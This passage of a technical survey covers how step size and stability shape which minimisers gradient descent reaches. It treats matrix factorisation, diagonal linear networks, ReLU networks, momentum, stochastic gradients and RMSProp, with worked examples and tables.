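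In the runs without added noise, the training loss sometimes spiked even after it had fallen to 10⁻¹², and after each spike the trace, the nuclear norm and the test loss were all lower. This resembles a catapult, but Gatmiry and colleagues say they have no complete explanation.

Depth has the opposite effect when the factors are vectors multiplied entry by entry. Ding and colleagues show that with k such factors, the flattest solutions minimise a weighted sum of |xᵢ|^(2−2/k). For k = 2 this is a weighted ℓ1 norm, which favours sparse solutions, but as k grows it approaches a sum of squares, which does not. In their tests with 1,000 unknowns and at most five nonzero coefficients, two factors recovered the coefficients exactly, and the error grew considerably with k. Gatmiry and colleagues get a different result because full matrices have off-diagonal entries, which add curvature even where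 they are zero.

Gradient descent can also find low-rank matrices with small steps, when no minimiser within reach is unstable, so any benefit of large steps has to be measured against this baseline. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2021) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that gradient flow on symmetric products UUᵀ, started from a tiny initialisation, behaves like a greedy algorithm that raises the rank by one only when it can no longer reduce the loss at the current rank. If the whole matrix is observed and U starts at √α times the identity, the component with eigenvalue μ appears at about time ln(1/α)/(2μ), so components with larger eigenvalues appear first.

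### The largest eigenvalue and the trace

The stability condition limits the largest eigenvalue, not the trace. For matrix sensing with the loss averaged over n measurements, the direction of largest curvature from the fully observed problem changes the product by a rank-one matrix. Under the restricted isometry property, the sharpness of a perfect fit is therefore at least

(1 − δ)(σ₁(U)² + σ₁(V)²) ≥ 2(1 − δ)σ₁(X).

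A stable minimiser must then satisfy σ₁(X) ≤ 1/((1 − δ)η). This bound limits the largest singular value of the prediction but does not favour low rank. A 60 × 60 matrix whose singular values all equal 1 satisfies it whenever a rank-one matrix with singular value 1 does, although its nuclear norm is 60 times larger.

Bounding the trace through the sharpness gives an error guarantee no better than predicting zero everywhere. The Hessian at a perfect fit has at most n nonzero eigenvalues, and at a stable minimiser each is at most 2/η, so the trace is at most 2n/η. For a d × d matrix and two factors, the formula of Gatmiry and colleagues then limits the nuclear norm of X to n/((1 − δ)ηd). For M itself to have a stable factorisation, η can be at most about 1/σ₁, where σ₁ is the largest singular value of M, so this limit is at least about nσ₁/d. Inserting this value into the error bound gives an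 error of order nσ₁²/d. Since the bound requires n to be at least of order rd, this error is at least of order rσ₁², which is no smaller than ‖M‖², the error from predicting zero.

That calculation shows only that this way of proving a guarantee fails. In a small matrix completion problem, the stability condition can also exclude the low-rank solution. Let M be a 2 × 2 matrix with observed entries M₁₁ = M₁₂ = M₂₁ = 1, and let z be the value that a perfect fit gives to the missing entry. The only rank-one completion has z = 1.

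At a perfect fit, the nonzero curvatures are the eigenvalues of a 3 × 3 matrix with one row for each observed entry. If u₁ and u₂ are the rows of U, and v₁ and v₂ are the rows of V, the diagonal element for the observed entry (i, j) is ‖uᵢ‖² + ‖vⱼ‖². The off-diagonal elements are v₁·v₂ for the two observations in the same row of M, u₁·u₂ for the two in the same column, and 0 for the remaining pair.

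- For z = 1, the flattest factorisation sets u₁ = u₂ = v₁ = v₂ = 1. The diagonal elements are 2 and the two nonzero off-diagonal ones are 1, so the sharpness is 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41.
- For z = −1, one can make u₁ perpendicular to u₂ and v₁ perpendicular to v₂, with every row of squared length √2. The off-diagonal elements vanish, and all three eigenvalues equal 2√2 ≈ 2.83. No perfect fit has a lower sharpness.

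The rank-one completion forces the rows to be parallel, so the curvatures from different observations reinforce each other.

| Completion | Least trace | Least sharpness | Unstable for η above |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1, rank one | 6 | 3.41 | 0.586 |
| z = −1, rank two | 8.25 | 2.83 | 0.707 |

Over all completions, the trace is smallest at z = 1, where it is 6. But for step sizes between 0.586 and 0.707, every factorisation of the rank-one completion is unstable, and every stable minimiser gives the missing entry a value below 1. If M has rank one, a step size in this range therefore rules out the correct completion.

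A low trace implies a low sharpness, since no eigenvalue exceeds the sum of them all, but the converse is false. The recovery theorems therefore apply to gradient descent only if something besides stability lowers the trace. Adding noise to the targets can do this, as in the experiments of Gatmiry and colleagues.

### Sparse regression with diagonal networks

The model with two features is a small diagonal linear network, which predicts β·x with βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Researchers train such networks on fewer examples than coefficients to study sparse regression, in which only a few true coefficients are nonzero.

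At a perfect fit, the curvature in a direction w is the average of (g·w)² over the training examples, where g is the gradient of the prediction for each example. Stability has two consequences, which follow from two choices of w.

1. Let w change only uᵢ and vᵢ. The curvature is then uᵢ² + vᵢ², which is at least 2|βᵢ|, times the mean square of feature i. At a stable minimiser, |βᵢ| times this mean square is therefore at most 1/η for every i.
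2. Let w point along the average of the gradients g. Since the average of squares is at least the square of the average, the curvature is at least the squared length of the average gradient. A stable minimiser must therefore satisfy Σmᵢ²|βᵢ| ≤ 1/η, where mᵢ is the mean of feature i.

The first condition limits the largest coefficients and corresponds to the limit on σ₁(X). It works against a sparse true solution with a few large coefficients, because solutions that spread the fit over many small coefficients satisfy it more easily. The second condition limits a weighted ℓ1 norm and can favour sparse solutions, but it imposes no constraint when all features have mean zero.

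This distinction helps reconcile two results that appear to conflict. *Implicit Bias of the Step Size in Linear Diagonal Neural Networks* (2022) proves that stable minimisers have a bounded weighted ℓ1 norm and that this leads to good generalisation in sparse regression. The benefit appears with non-centred data, whose features have nonzero means, because a large step can then lead to a sparse solution even when gradient flow from the same start would not.

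Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, found the reverse for full-batch gradient descent on centred Gaussian inputs. They start with every vᵢ at zero and every uᵢ at √2α. If a run with any sequence of step sizes converges to a perfect fit, the fit approximately minimises the same function of β as gradient flow would, but with an effective starting scale that differs between coefficients. For a constant step size η, the squared effective scale of coefficient i is α² times the product over all steps of

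|1 − η²gᵢ²|,

where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to βᵢ at that step. This is the identity for the imbalance a² − b² of two numbers, applied to each pair (uᵢ, vᵢ) separately.

When α is small and equal for all coefficients, gradient flow approximately minimises the ℓ1 norm, which helps sparse recovery. Large steps shrink the effective scales further. This would bring the solution closer to the smallest ℓ1 norm if all scales shrank equally. If some scales shrink more than others, the coefficients whose scales shrank most are penalised more.

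For full-batch gradient descent, the derivatives gᵢ are largest for the coefficients that are nonzero in the true model, so the penalty is largest on those coefficients. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the training data at each step, has gradients of roughly equal size in every coefficient, so its penalties are nearly uniform and larger steps help it generalise.

In their main experiment, Even and colleagues used 20 examples, 30 coefficients (three of them nonzero) and α = 0.1. As the step size grew, test loss fell for stochastic gradient descent on single examples and rose for full-batch gradient descent. In a second experiment, they ran both methods on 100 random data sets, each with 50 examples and 100 coefficients. The stochastic method penalised the coefficients uniformly, while the full-batch method concentrated the penalties on the true nonzero coefficients.

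They also followed one full-batch run with a step size that made the sparse solution unstable. The nonzero coefficients oscillated and drifted towards zero until the curvature was just below 2/η. The same happens in the run with two features at η = 0.8, because the coefficient that oscillates most is the one that gradient flow would have made large.

Their theorems prove convergence only for step sizes no larger than a constant divided by the product of the data's curvature and a bound on the size of the coefficients. For larger steps, up to the divergence limit, their explanation relies on experiments and approximate arguments.

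### Stable minimisers of small ReLU networks

Stability restricts the learned function more directly in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry) studies the functions that stable minima represent, including minima where the loss has a kink. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers noisy targets and networks that do not fit the data perfectly.

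With a single input variable, such a network is a piecewise linear function. Qiao and colleagues prove that gradient descent with step size η can stably converge only to functions whose total change in slope, weighted by where the changes occur, is at most about

1/η − ½,

plus terms that grow with the noise and with the error against the true function. If those terms are negligible, the limit is 9.5 at η = 0.1 and 2 at η = 0.4. A function that follows every noisy data point needs many changes of slope, so a large step prevents this kind of overfitting. They derive a nearly optimal rate of error for estimating functions of one variable, without any explicit penalty on the parameters. In their simulations, large steps gave fits with few linear pieces.

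The averaging argument from the diagonal model suggests why the largest eigenvalue is informative here. A ReLU neuron's output is never negative, so its mean is positive unless the neuron is inactive on the whole training set. The features of active neurons are therefore never centred, which makes the limit on a weighted sum of neuron sizes nontrivial.

By the same argument, a neuron that is active on only a few examples can have large weights and still satisfy the limit, because it contributes little to the average gradient. With one input variable, only neurons whose kinks lie near the ends of the data can be active on so few examples. With many input variables, most directions have some hyperplane that cuts off just a few points.

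Tongtong Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, proved that stable minima still generalise, but that their error falls with more data at a rate that deteriorates exponentially as the number of input variables grows. They proved lower bounds as well as upper bounds, so a sharper analysis cannot remove the effect.

Step size can also determine whether a network learns a useful feature. *Learning threshold neurons via the “edge of stability”* (2022) analyses simplified two-layer networks and finds a sharp step-size threshold below which gradient descent fails to learn neurons that respond only above a certain input level.

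### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues (2017) argued that sharpness cannot explain generalisation in networks whose parameters can be rescaled without changing the output, because rescaling can make any good solution arbitrarily sharp. Factorisation models have this property, since (cU, V/c) makes the same predictions as (U, V) for every nonzero c.

Gatmiry and colleagues reply that their theorem is compatible with this. The theorem is that the minimisers with the least trace generalise well, which does not imply that every minimiser that generalises well is flat.

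For gradient descent, the objection means that a function is not excluded just because one parameter setting that represents it is unstable. In the model with two features, the setting u₁ = 2, v₁ = ½, u₂ = v₂ = 0 gives β = (1, 0) with sharpness 4.25, so it is unstable at η = 0.8. The setting u₁ = v₁ = 1, with u₂ = v₂ = 0, gives the same predictions with sharpness 2 and is stable. A step size excludes a function only if even the function's flattest parametrisation is unstable at that step size. Any perfect fit with finite parameters is therefore still allowed when the step size is small enough.

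Minimising over parametrisations removes the dependence on c, but the least sharpness still depends on the units of the data. In the example with two features, let γᵢ = βᵢxᵢ be the contribution of feature i to the prediction. The least sharpness is 2(|x₁γ₁| + |x₂γ₂|), so a feature adds more sharpness per unit of contribution when its values are larger. At x = (1, 2), the flattest solution uses only the first feature. If the second feature is recorded in units four times as large, the input becomes (1, ½). The set of functions that fit the training example is unchanged, but the flattest solution now uses only the second feature and has sharpness 1.

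The ℓ1 norm depends on units too, and in this example it favours the opposite feature before and after the change. Neither quantity determines which feature is relevant without some assumption about how the data were scaled. The recovery theorems make such an assumption by requiring Gaussian measurements or the restricted isometry property, under which all directions have about the same scale.

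## Whether the result holds for noisy gradients, momentum and neural networks

The proof that almost no run converges to an unstable minimiser requires that the update expand some deviations near the minimiser and not send a set of positive volume into a set of zero volume. Other optimisers often meet both conditions, with a different limit on the sharpness, and so does gradient descent on many neural networks, away from the kinks in their activations.

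### Momentum

Heavy-ball momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to each gradient step, with β between 0 and 1:

new x = x − η∇L(x) + β(x − previous x).

The state of the optimiser is now a pair of successive points. Near a minimiser, a deviation along an eigenvector with curvature λ has two multipliers, the solutions ν of

ν² − (1 + β − ηλ)ν + β = 0.

The product of the two multipliers is β, which is below 1, so a multiplier ν can have absolute value 1 only if it equals 1, which requires λ = 0, or −1, which requires ηλ = 2(1 + β). Bolte and colleagues conclude that, for almost every step size and start, a heavy-ball run that converges ends at a point where every Hessian eigenvalue lies between 0 and 2(1 + β)/η. Heavy ball can therefore converge to sharper minimisers than gradient descent can.

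Nesterov's method evaluates the gradient at the extrapolated point x + β(x − previous x). The same calculation gives the limit (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η), which is below 2/η and approaches 4/(3η) as β approaches 1.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, designed to find flat minimisers, takes the gradient at a point slightly uphill from the current one. The unnormalised form uses the point x + ρ∇L(x), and the limit becomes λ(1 + ρλ) ≤ 2/η. The method can also stop at points where the gradient of the loss is not zero.

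The last column of the table applies these limits to two matrices with σ₁ = 1, for which the least sharpness is 2.

| Optimiser | Largest stable sharpness at η = 0.01 | Step size above which every minimiser is unstable, σ₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 200 | 1 |
| Heavy ball, β = 0.9 | 380 | 1.9 |
| Nesterov, β = 0.9 | 136 | 0.68 |
| Unnormalised sharpness-aware, ρ = 0.1 | 40 | 0.83 |

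Heavy-ball momentum makes it easier to prove that preimages of null sets are null. Given two successive points, one can solve the update for the point before them, so the map on pairs of successive points has a smooth inverse at every step size. The proof therefore doesn't need to exclude exceptional step sizes.

The theorem covers almost every pair of initial points, but training normally starts at rest, with both points equal. Such pairs form a null set, so the theorem may not apply to them. For a quadratic loss this makes no difference, because a deviation at rest always has a component in the expanding direction. For other losses, the theorem alone does not rule out convergence to an unstable minimiser from many starts at rest.

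Momentum raises the heavy-ball limit, but the measured eigenvalues fell when Bolte and colleagues trained a small ReLU network on the MNIST handwritten digits with η = 0.01 and random batches of 128 images. The largest Hessian eigenvalues at the end of training were smaller with β = 0.9 than without momentum. This does not violate the limit, which is only an upper bound, but it shows that the bound is a poor predictor of how momentum changes the endpoint. Bolte and colleagues suggest that momentum averages out some of the noise from the random batches, which their theory leaves out, but they do not resolve the discrepancy.

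### Random batches

Suppose the loss is the average loss over N examples, and stochastic gradient descent uses one example, drawn at random, at each step. At a perfect fit, every example's loss has zero gradient, so no step moves the parameters. But near the fit, each step multiplies a small deviation by a matrix that depends on the example drawn.

Chemnitz and Engel (2025), in *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning*, replace the 2/η rule with the sign of an average growth rate. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the model's prediction for example i. A step on that example multiplies a small deviation by I − ηgᵢgᵢᵀ. If Pₙ is the product of n such matrices for randomly drawn examples, the growth rate is

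Λ = limit of (1/n) × the expected value of log‖Pₙ‖ as n grows,

where Pₙ acts only on deviations in the span of the gᵢ, the directions across the valley. Over many steps, a typical deviation changes by a factor of about e^Λ per step. Almost every random sequence of examples gives the same rate, which mathematicians call the largest Lyapunov exponent. For full-batch gradient descent, the same definition gives a negative number exactly when the sharpness is below 2/η.

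Computing Λ requires only the N × N matrix G of inner products gᵢ·gⱼ. The matrix for example i becomes I − ηGᵢ, where Gᵢ is G with every row except row i set to zero. If a long random sequence of these matrices is applied to a vector, the logarithm of the vector's total growth factor, divided by the number of steps, estimates Λ.

In a small case Λ has a closed form. Let the model predict abx, with two training examples: x = 1 with target 1, and x = 2 with target 2. The perfect fits are again the points with ab = 1. Write s = a² + b². Across the valley, the first example multiplies a deviation by 1 − ηs and the second by 1 − 4ηs, so

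Λ = ½(log|1 − ηs| + log|1 − 4ηs|).

With single-example steps, the expected logarithm of the factor multiplying the deviation is negative for ηs below 1.25 (at ηs = ¼ and ηs = 1 it is minus infinity). Full-batch gradient descent multiplies the deviation by 1 − 2.5ηs, so it is stable only when ηs is below 0.8. Every perfect fit has s of at least 2, so at η = 0.5 all of them are unstable under full-batch training, but those with s below 2.5 are stable under single-example steps.

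At s = 2.2, for instance, the multipliers are −0.1 and −3.4. A typical deviation shrinks to about 0.58 times its size at each step, but its mean square grows almost sixfold because a few unlucky sequences dominate the mean. Chemnitz and Engel's criterion is weaker than earlier ones for a similar reason.

Sampling can also tighten the step-size limit. For the balanced fit of M = diag(4, 1), with each of the four entries treated as an example, the gradients of the fitted entries are orthogonal and have squared lengths 8, 5, 5 and 2. Single-example steps are therefore stable only for η below 0.25. The loss averaged over the entries has sharpness 2, so full-batch steps are stable up to η = 1.

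Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar computed both criteria for a ReLU network with two weights. In one setting, the stable minimisers of the stochastic method were a strict subset of those of the full-batch method. In another, with a different step size and data distribution, the two sets did not overlap.

Chemnitz and Engel prove a result on each side of zero:

- If Λ < 0 at a perfect fit, stochastic gradient descent has a positive probability of converging to a perfect fit in any given neighbourhood of it, however small.
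- If Λ > 0, the fit has a neighbourhood in which the run converges to a perfect fit with probability zero.

By the earlier covering argument, the probability of converging to any fit with Λ > 0 is therefore zero, just as for full-batch descent.

The theorem assumes that the gradients gᵢ are linearly independent at every perfect fit, that the starting distribution has positive density everywhere, and that no example's update maps a set of positive measure into a null set. The fit must also be regular, meaning that no ‖gᵢ‖² equals 1/η or 2/η and that the examples do not split into two groups with mutually orthogonal gradients. The two worked examples violate the first and last of these conditions, so they illustrate only the calculation of Λ.

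The theorem leaves out the case Λ = 0 and covers only models with one output and batches of one example. Chemnitz and Engel also give the growth rate for larger batches, but have not adapted the regularity condition to them. Classification with cross-entropy loss is harder to include because the loss reaches zero only as the parameters go to infinity, so there is no minimiser to analyse.

### Noise that never vanishes

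The noise from random batches disappears at a perfect fit, but other noise that remains there can select a minimiser even when the step size is too small to make nearby minimisers unstable. *Noisy Gradient Descent Converges to Flat Minima for Nonconvex Matrix Factorization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a rank-one matrix with σ₁ = 1 and single-column factors u and v. At each step, the algorithm adds independent Gaussian noise to both factors, computes the gradient at the perturbed point and applies it to the unperturbed one.

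On average, this is gradient descent on the loss averaged over the noise. Expanding the square shows that the averaged loss is, up to a constant,

½‖uvᵀ − M‖² + ½(p‖v‖² + q‖u‖²),

where p and q are the expected squared lengths of the noise added to u and to v. The noise therefore acts as an ℓ2 penalty on the factors. Of the infinitely many minimisers, only two remain, and they satisfy ‖u‖²/‖v‖² = p/q.

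With p = q, the selected minimisers are balanced and therefore close to the flattest perfect fits. Liu and colleagues prove that, for small enough noise and step size, the run gets within any required distance of one of these fits with high probability, from any starting point. This takes on the order of 1/(ηp) steps, up to logarithmic factors. Once the loss is small, the noise slowly shrinks the larger factor and grows the smaller one.

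The noise ratio determines the endpoint, so noise does not always lead to the flattest minimum. If p is four times q, the selected fits have ‖u‖ = 2‖v‖ and sharpness close to 2.5, while the lowest possible sharpness is 2. Liu and colleagues point out that batch noise is harder to analyse because it depends on the parameters in a complicated way.

### Networks with kinks

The argument for factorisation models applies with little change to neural networks with smooth activations. ReLU and similar activations have kinks, where the Hessian does not exist. For networks with such activations, Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar proved a preimage theorem in October 2025 that holds at almost every step size. It covers all piecewise analytic activations, whose pieces are given by convergent power series, and applies to fully connected, convolutional and softmax attention layers with any analytic loss function.

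Two functions can each be analytic outside a null set while their composition is not, because the inner function may send every input to points where the outer function is not analytic. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar use the layered structure to rule this out. Each layer multiplies its input by its own weight matrix. When the input is not zero, varying those weights moves the product in every direction, so only a null set of weights places it where the activation is not analytic. Induction over the layers then shows that the loss is analytic outside a closed null set. Outside that set, the determinant of I − ηH is also analytic, and for almost every η it vanishes only on a null set.

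The result holds for any number of training examples, so it applies to each step of stochastic gradient descent, and the step size can vary as long as it avoids the exceptional values. The result also proves the assumption about preimages that Chemnitz and Engel make. It extends to unstable cycles, such as those in the earlier analysis of step sizes above 1/σ₁, because repeating the update several times gives another map with the same property.

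A gap remains for overparameterised networks whose loss has kinks. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar note that one must also show that the unstable minimisers form a null set, which other work has proved for smooth activations. This also holds with kinks, because the kinks form a null set and, where the loss is smooth, a minimiser with a positive curvature lies on a surface of lower dimension. It is harder to determine which starting points converge to a minimiser on a kink, since the argument with two separating orbits requires the update to be smooth there.

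A loss with one weight w shows that the 2/η rule can fail at a kink:

½(1.2w² + 1.8 ReLU(w)²).

The loss has its minimiser at w = 0, with curvature 3 for positive w and 1.2 for negative w. At η = 1 the stability limit 2/η is 2, so the curvature on the right side exceeds it. However, a gradient step multiplies positive w by −2 and negative w by −0.2, so every two steps multiply w by 0.4, and gradient descent converges to zero from every start. From w = 1, for example, the iterates are −2, 0.4, −0.8 and 0.16.

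### Why the theorem gives only an upper bound

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that in full-batch training the sharpness rises to 2/η, a regime called the edge of stability. When they trained with random batches, the sharpness stopped rising before it reached 2/η, which suggests that a different quantity sets the limit. Chemnitz and Engel propose tracking Λ instead of the sharpness during training, but do not run the experiment.

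The theorem explains only why a convergent run cannot end with a sharpness above 2/η. Its proof does not show that sharpness rises towards this limit, and the factorisation model shows that it does not always rise. For example, the earlier start (0.1, 0.3) leads to a sharpness close to 2 even at η = 0.01, where the limit is 200. Bolte and colleagues state that no one has yet proved that the sharpness of neural networks reaches the limit.

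Whether training reaches the edge of stability also depends on the loss. Bolte and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 5,000 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 for 10,000 full-batch steps at η = 0.01. With gradient descent and three sharpness-aware methods, the largest eigenvalue ended well below its theoretical limit. They attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which makes the edge of stability harder to reproduce.

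Liang and Montúfar tested whether a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons shows the same unpredictability as their factorisation model. They trained it on 50 images from two CIFAR-10 classes, with squared loss and up to 5,000 full-batch steps. All runs started from the same random initialisation and differed only in the step size η. At moderate step sizes, the final sharpness stayed close to 2/η and varied smoothly with η. At larger ones, it changed erratically with η and took almost every value below 2/η.

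The scatter agrees with their theorem for the product of two vectors, in which every stable sharpness occurs near the boundary of the convergence region. The behaviour at moderate steps does not appear in the factorisation, where gradient descent from an ordinary start ends almost where gradient flow would. The experiment used 50 images and a single start, so it shows that both regimes can occur in a network, but not how common they are.

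Runs with momentum β = 0.9 also had two regimes. At small steps, however, the final sharpness values clustered instead of following the heavy-ball limit, (2 + 2β)/η. These runs used the full batch, so batch noise cannot be the only reason the limit is a poor predictor of final sharpness.

In another experiment, Liang and Montúfar trained networks with hidden layers of 25 neurons from a 300 × 300 grid of starting points, with η fixed at 0.05. Both the final loss and the final sharpness formed fractal patterns, with or without an ℓ2 penalty. For two vectors, the boundary of the convergence region is fractal only with the penalty, but in their runs with three matrix factors it looked fractal even without one.

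### Optimisers that rescale the gradient

Adaptive optimisers, which are standard for large networks, change the condition for instability. RMSProp divides each component of the gradient by √v + ε, where v is a running average of that component's square and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Near a minimiser the gradients are tiny, so the divisor is almost ε and the effective step size is about η/ε.

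Loh, Mireles-James and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold*, studied RMSProp on quadratic losses with a single minimiser. The minimiser is unstable when the step size η exceeds 2ε/λ, where λ is the largest curvature. With the common setting ε = 10⁻⁸ and η = 0.001, it is unstable whenever λ is above 0.00002. If the same limit applied to factorisation with a target of ordinary size, no perfect fit would be stable at any practical step size.

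Gradient descent on a quadratic diverges above its threshold, but RMSProp does not. Loh and colleagues prove that every RMSProp run eventually enters and stays in a region around the minimiser whose width is at most proportional to η. When a deviation grows, the running average of squared gradients grows with it and makes later steps smaller.

With one parameter, the simplest such motion is easy to compute. Suppose that x alternates between two opposite values. The running average then settles at √v = λ|x|, and the step must equal −2x, which gives

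|x| = η/2 − ε/λ.

This is positive exactly when η is above the threshold. For tiny ε, the run oscillates about half a step size from the minimiser, whatever the curvature. Loh and colleagues show that, for typical quadratics in any dimension, an attracting two-step cycle appears just above the threshold. In numerical experiments with larger steps, they found more complicated motion, including chaos. Reducing η shrinks the region, so a run with a decreasing step size can still get close to the minimiser.

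The 2ε/λ threshold is therefore of little use for predicting where RMSProp goes around a valley of perfect fits, because a run can stay close to an unstable fit. The relevant curvature depends on the current rescaling. Loh and colleagues cite network experiments in which the largest eigenvalue after this rescaling often stays near the stability limit. Their own quadratic model has only one minimiser, so it cannot show whether the oscillation moves a run along a valley towards flatter fits.
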